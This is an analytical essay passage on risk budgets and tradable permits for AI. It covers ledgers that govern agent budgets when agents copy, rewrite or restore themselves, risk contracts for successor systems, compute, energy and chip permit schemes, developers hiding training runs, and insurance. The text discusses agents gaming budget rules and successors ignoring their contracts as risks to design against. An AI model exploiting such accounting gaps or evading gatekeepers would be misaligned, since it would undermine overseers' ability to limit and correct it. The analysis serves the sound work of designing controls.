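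Such an error may not show up in the ledger. When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler halved the correct charges in their simulation, the company exceeded its tolerance in 32% of runs while its accounts looked normal. Charges four times too high cut purchases to 5% of the proposed value, which a company would quickly notice. Savings that come from undercharging are therefore more likely to persist.

Saved budget can also be a problem when an agent gains new tools. An agent might save budget while it can only read files and then gain the ability to move money. If the gatekeeper knows how risky a payment is, it can deduct the right amount of budget for each one, and the savings cover fewer actions. But the gatekeeper's risk estimates are least tested for new tools, and a large balance lets the agent use a new tool many times before anyone finds a mistake in the estimate.

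It is harder still when the agent changes itself. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* points out that a change, once in use, alters the conditions under which the system judges it. The proposed test corrects for this shift, but the paper does not claim to prove the whole arrangement safe.

The simplest precaution is to cancel savings after any major change to the model, its tools or the risk estimates. But agents, or the staff who run them, would then have a reason to use up their savings before an update, as companies did with nitrogen oxide allowances that were about to expire. The developer could instead freeze the balance and release it gradually as evidence about the new charges comes in. Under either rule, an agent that is updated often gains little from saving.

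### Balances and debts after copying

A power company keeps its allowance account when it replaces a boiler. An AI agent may split into two copies, rewrite its own code or return to an earlier version, and the ledger needs a rule for what happens to the unused budget in each case. If an agent has used 30 of its 100 units, Zhu and Wang would treat the remaining 70 as follows.

| Event | Treatment of the balance |
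|---|---|
| A new version replaces the agent | The new version gets at most 70, and the old one loses its access |
| The agent splits into copies | The copies share at most 70, and the original loses its access |
| The developer restores an earlier version | It counts as a new successor and gets at most 70, even if it had 100 when the developer saved it |
| The group needs more budget | An independent authority must issue a new grant |

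The ledger must block the old version and admit the new one in a single step, because a crash between two separate steps could leave both able to act. While a replacement is pending, the old version cannot use any of the budget. If the authority cuts off an agent, all its descendants lose their budgets too, and any that are offline find out when they next try to act.

Zhu and Wang's prototype made the expected decision in all 64 test runs, which covered 32 cases in two setups. This supports the logic of the rules, but the proofs assume that every relevant action passes through the gatekeeper.

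Zhu and Wang limit how much agents can use under each grant and how much budget all active agents can hold at one time, but these limits don't cap total use across successive grants. If a group uses 100 units and then receives a new grant of 100, it has never held more than 100, but it can use 200 in total. Someone therefore has to limit how often the authority issues new grants.

Their balances cannot fall below zero, so the scheme has no rule for debts. By the same reasoning, a replacement agent should inherit a debt of 20 units, and two copies should owe 20 in total instead of 20 each. Making the company responsible for the debt would be safer still, because otherwise it could delete an indebted agent and start a new one with a clean account. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's ledger checks every action against the accounts of the agent, its group and the company, and a debt in the company's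 account would remain after the agent is deleted.

*Risk Contracts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers AI systems that build their own successors. Each system has a budget for the chance that it destroys the world. Before passing on any budget, it must subtract the chance that its successor will ignore the contract. A system with a budget of 1% and a 0.2% chance of building such a successor could pass on at most 0.8%. The post suggests a far smaller starting budget of five in a trillion.

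If the chain of successors may continue forever, each system can pass on only a fraction of its budget. Suppose every system spends half on the chance of disobedience and passes on the other half. The tenth system then has 1/512 of the original budget, and each creator must make its successor twice as reliable as the one before. The post assumes that each additional unit of safety work halves the chance of failure. If the first successor takes one unit of work, ten successors take 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 units in total, and twenty take 210. The work could grow faster in practice, because more capable systems may be harder to check.

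Commenters doubted that anyone could measure such small risks. The post's author replied that a reliable upper bound would be enough, as in calculations for rocket parts. Another commenter pointed to Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed although its models had shown little risk. A bound on the chance that a new AI system will break its contract would depend on a much less tested model.

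One commenter also argued that a budget should renew after a safe period. Someone who drives to the cinema and comes home unharmed can reasonably take the same risk the next week. This reasoning works for a decision about that week alone, but a developer setting a rule for a whole chain of AI systems has to consider all of them in advance. If every surviving generation received a new budget of 1% and used all of it, the chance of a catastrophe within 100 generations would be about 63%.

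## Tradable permits between AI developers

One company can keep a single ledger for all its agents, but competing developers can share a cap only if a regulator or an international agreement sets it. Three recent proposals would let developers trade under such a cap. Because risk is hard to measure, the proposals instead cap the computing power that developers use to train advanced models, the energy they use to run finished ones, or the number of chips and robots they build. These quantities are easier to count, but risk can rise even when they fall.

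Some laws already use computing power as a threshold. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists the EU's AI Act, which requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53, which sets transparency and incident-reporting duties above 10²⁶. These duties apply to each developer that crosses the threshold, regardless of how many others have crossed it, and the developer receives no permit it could sell.

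### Risk-weighted permits for training

The proposal closest to a tradable risk budget comes from Christoph's World Economic Forum article, *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes, cap the computing available for them over a period, and issue permits in units of computing. Independent evaluations would set a multiplier for each developer, so that one with strong safeguards and a low risk of misuse would need fewer permits for the same computing. Random audits and escalating penalties would enforce the system.

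Suppose developers A and B each want to use 100 units of computing. A's multiplier is 1 and B's is 2, so A needs 100 permits and B needs 200. If a permit costs $1 million, B pays $100 million more than A for the same amount of computing. B would save money by spending less than $100 million on safeguards that lowered its multiplier to 1.

The 300 permits in this example cover 300 units of computing at a multiplier of 1 but 150 at a multiplier of 2. As with trading ratios between power plants, the regulator caps the estimated harm, and the physical total can vary. The estimate is only as accurate as the multipliers. For example, each unit of A's computing might create one unit of risk and each unit of B's might create four, although the evaluators have given B a multiplier of 2.

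| Use of the 300 permits | A's computing | B's computing | Risk on paper | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer uses its own | 100 | 100 | 300 | 500 |
| B buys all of A's | 0 | 150 | 300 | 600 |
| A buys all of B's | 300 | 0 | 300 | 300 |

B will outbid A if a unit of computing is worth more than twice as much to B as to A. With the right multiplier, B would outbid A only if the unit were worth more than four times as much to B. The mistake does harm even without trade, and trade can add to the harm by moving more computing to the developer whose risk the evaluators have underestimated.

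The multiplier also treats risk as proportional to computing. If A used all 300 units in one run, it might produce a model with dangerous abilities that no run of 100 units would have produced, in which case the last row of the table would be much too optimistic. Evaluators would have trouble foreseeing this, because a developer needs its permits before it trains the model, when only its safeguards and earlier models can be tested.

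Christoph acknowledges that computing is not the same as harm and wants permits to work alongside evaluations, incident reporting and rules for particular uses. He compares the multipliers to the rules that make banks hold more capital against riskier loans, and argues that imperfect pricing is better than none. That is plausible when the pricing errors are small or unrelated to what developers want, but less convincing if evaluators tend to underestimate the risk of the most profitable training.

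### Energy allowances for running models

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes tradable allowances for the power that large AI companies use for inference, which means running a trained model to answer users. The aim is to make AI more efficient, which Bornstein and Bedi expect to cut emissions and help academics and small companies compete. They leave out training because they think capping it would be unrealistic and would damage research. A company could therefore train a dangerous model without using any allowances.

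A government would give allowances away free, partly to discourage companies from moving abroad. Each company would receive

A = O × B × C

where O is the amount of computing it does, B is a benchmark for the power needed per unit of computing, and C is a factor that the government can raise or lower, for instance to reward clean energy. Suppose two companies each do 1,000 units of computing, the benchmark is 0.9 and C is 1, so each gets 900 allowances. One needs only 0.8 allowances per unit, so it uses 800 and can sell 100. The other needs 1.0 and has to buy 100.

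Bornstein and Bedi then work out how much computing a company would choose. In their model, the error in its AI's answers is x^(−k), where x is the amount of computing and k determines how quickly more computing reduces the error. Each unit costs a. The company minimises the error plus the cost, so it adds computing until the next unit reduces the error by exactly a:

x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

If the company can sell the right to a unit of computing at price b, using that unit means giving up b as well as paying a:

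x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1))

This is less than before if b is above zero. With k = 1 and a and b both 0.01, the company cuts its computing from 10 units to about 7.1. The number of allowances it receives determines only whether it buys or sells. If it receives enough allowances for 10 units, it sells allowances for 2.9, and if it receives enough for 5, it buys allowances for 2.1.

But the model takes the price as given. If every company were like this one and had enough allowances for 10 units, they would all want to sell, so the price would fall to zero and each company would go back to using 10 units. The proof therefore requires allowances to be scarce, which they were not in the EU's first trading period.

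The allocation formula makes scarcity harder to achieve because a company that does more computing qualifies for more allowances. If its power use exactly matches the benchmark, the company eventually gets back the allowances it used for each extra unit of computing. Giving cement plants allowances in proportion to output would remove the cap on free allowances in the same way. The formula limits power per unit of computing, but total power use can keep growing unless the government lowers the benchmark fast enough.

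Companies could save unused allowances for later years, although the model covers only one year and omits saving. What a saved allowance permits would change over time, whereas an allowance for a tonne of carbon dioxide keeps roughly the same meaning. Bornstein and Bedi cite a more than thirtyfold fall in Google's emissions per prompt. If most of that came from lower energy use, an allowance saved before the improvement would cover about 30 times as many prompts afterwards. The problem would be more serious for saved training permits, because better algorithms let a developer train a more capable model with the same amount of computing.

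### Permits to build chips and robots

The most ambitious permit scheme is part of "Plan A", which Thomas Larsen and five co-authors set out in July 2026 in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. They present the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In their scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), which humanity delays until 2040.

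*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) quotes the passage on permits. Countries would confine AI-enabled industry to special economic zones and cap the total production of robots and computing hardware. They would auction permits to build either, companies could trade the permits freely, and the auction revenue would pay for a "Citizen's Dividend". According to a podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox, the cap would hold growth to one doubling a year. Ten years of doubling is roughly a thousandfold increase, so the cap would slow growth without setting a fixed limit.

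Growiec and colleagues find the scheme equivalent to a tax on computing hardware and robots that pays for a basic income. A small group would still own the machines, but everyone would receive some of the proceeds. They add that permits would be harder to evade than a tax, because companies would have to buy them before building anything.

A building permit controls risk only loosely. A chip used to design medicines needs the same permit as one used to train a dangerous model, and its owner can switch it from one use to the other. Chips also last for years, so one permit covers years of computing with no annual settlement. Plan A relies on other measures to limit what companies do with the chips, including full transparency about AI research, so that other countries can see what is happening and enforce safeguards.

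### Cheaper safety and optimistic bidders

The economic case for trading permits is the same for AI developers as for power plants. Developers that can lower their risk cheaply do so and sell their spare permits to the others, and the regulator does not have to know anyone's costs.

Trade also produces a price that engineers can use to judge precautions without asking a regulator about each one. *Secondary Risk Markets*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a project that could do $1 billion of damage. A one-in-a-million chance of that damage has an expected cost of $1,000, so a $5,000 precaution is worthwhile if it cuts the probability by six in a million, but not by four.

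A permit price, however, would depend on how scarce permits were and how much developers expected to earn with them, so it would not measure danger in this way. In the discussion under the post, one contributor imagines that companies are allowed to train only three AI systems a year and bid for the permits. The permits would tend to go to whoever expects the most profit from success, whereas society would prefer them to go to the company that others consider least likely to fail.

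Suppose two companies would each earn $10 billion from a successful model and nothing after a disaster. One puts the chance of disaster at 1% and would bid up to $9.9 billion for a permit. The other puts it at 20% and would bid up to $8 billion. If the chance is really 20% for both, the company that underestimated it wins the permit. In a carbon market, an over-optimistic bidder loses its own money and the cap still limits emissions, but in a market for AI permits, other people would suffer much of the harm from the mistake.

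Christoph's multiplier partly addresses this objection because it is based on independent evaluations. If the multiplier required the optimistic company to hold two permits for its model, that company could pay at most $4.95 billion for each, and the more cautious company would outbid it. But if both companies got the same multiplier, the optimist would still win. Another system considered in the discussion would have 11 votes on each training run and require the developer to buy at least six "yes" votes. This would favour projects that look safer to others, but it would not shift money from poor forecasters to good ones.

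### Split and hidden training

Under a permit system, the regulator also has to detect training runs. Christoph points out that cloud providers already meter and bill computing, which he considers even better to measure than carbon. He also warns that developers could split up their work to stay below the threshold.

Rahman examined a related way to evade the rules, in which a developer spreads one large training run over many small sites connected by ordinary internet lines. Each site is too small to need registration even under the strictest proposal in the literature. His simulation indicates that a well-funded developer could exceed the thresholds in current law this way. He extrapolated his estimates from smaller published experiments, though he says he usually assumed worse performance at larger scales.

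Evasion is expensive, which should limit how common it is. Rahman estimates that, at the EU's threshold, it costs about three times as much as training in one place. Exceeding California's higher threshold would take $3.8 billion of hardware, and a normal data centre could train an equally good model with about a fifth of the computation.

These costs roughly determine how high the permit price can go before cheating becomes profitable. If an ordinary run costs $100 million and a hidden one $300 million, hiding is cheaper once the permits for the run cost more than $200 million. If the permits cost $250 million, the developer would save $50 million by hiding the run. With a 10% chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $500 million to remove that gain. The maximum penalty under California's current law is $1 million. A tight cap needs stronger enforcement than a loose one because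 it raises the permit price.

Rahman recommends tracking chips, using forensic accounting, relying on whistleblowing to guard against secrecy, and registering clusters with a lot of memory as well as those with a lot of computing power. Permits for building chips are harder to evade in this way, because the company needs the same number of permits wherever it later puts the chips, though chips that already exist would still need tracking.

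A developer might also try to use phones and home computers, which no one would register. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay defending Plan A, reports the plan's estimate that training one frontier model this way would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. Nobody could enlist that many in secret. The essay concedes that this safety margin would shrink if production of consumer devices grew quickly.

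### Permits and insurance

A permit allows a developer to create a certain amount of risk, while insurance pays the people harmed. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage. An insurer would charge each at least $100 million. If all ten expect to earn more than their premiums, they will go ahead, and the chance of at least one disaster will be 9.6%. A regulator that issued permits for a total risk of 5% would stop five of them. But the permits would pay the victims nothing, so a government might want both permits and insurance.

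Insurance prices respond to danger more directly than permit prices do, but they can also favour optimists. In the main example in *Secondary Risk Markets*, Alice wants to borrow a $1,000 camera and needs someone to guarantee it. Bob thinks she has a 5% chance of breaking it, and Carol thinks 9%. Alice goes to Bob, who charges $51. If using the camera is worth $60 to her, she borrows it, but she would not have at $70, the price implied by the average of the two estimates.

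The post proposes letting Carol bet against Bob. An insurer like Bob would have to put up twice the possible damage. He would set aside half for victims and use the other half to back bets that the accident will happen. Anyone could buy these bets, at prices that rise in steps. If Bob underestimated the risk, he would lose money to Carol on average, and the market price would move towards the better forecast.

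Commenters pointed out that a side bet between Bob and Carol does not change what Alice pays unless her contract ties the premium to the market price. They also noted that Carol would have a reason to break the camera, because she would profit if it broke.

Neither insurance nor betting works properly for the worst AI risks. A company that expects a catastrophe to bankrupt it has little reason to care how far the damage exceeds its assets, and its insurer may be in the same position. Money set aside beforehand can pay for losses only up to the size of the fund. Nobody could collect on a bet after human extinction, so nobody has a financial reason to bet on it, however likely they think it is. That leaves ordinary liability insurance and bets on questions that will be answered early, such as how copyright lawsuits against AI companies will end. The prices of these policies and bets could make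 developers more careful about common harms, but people would learn little from them about the chance of a catastrophe.
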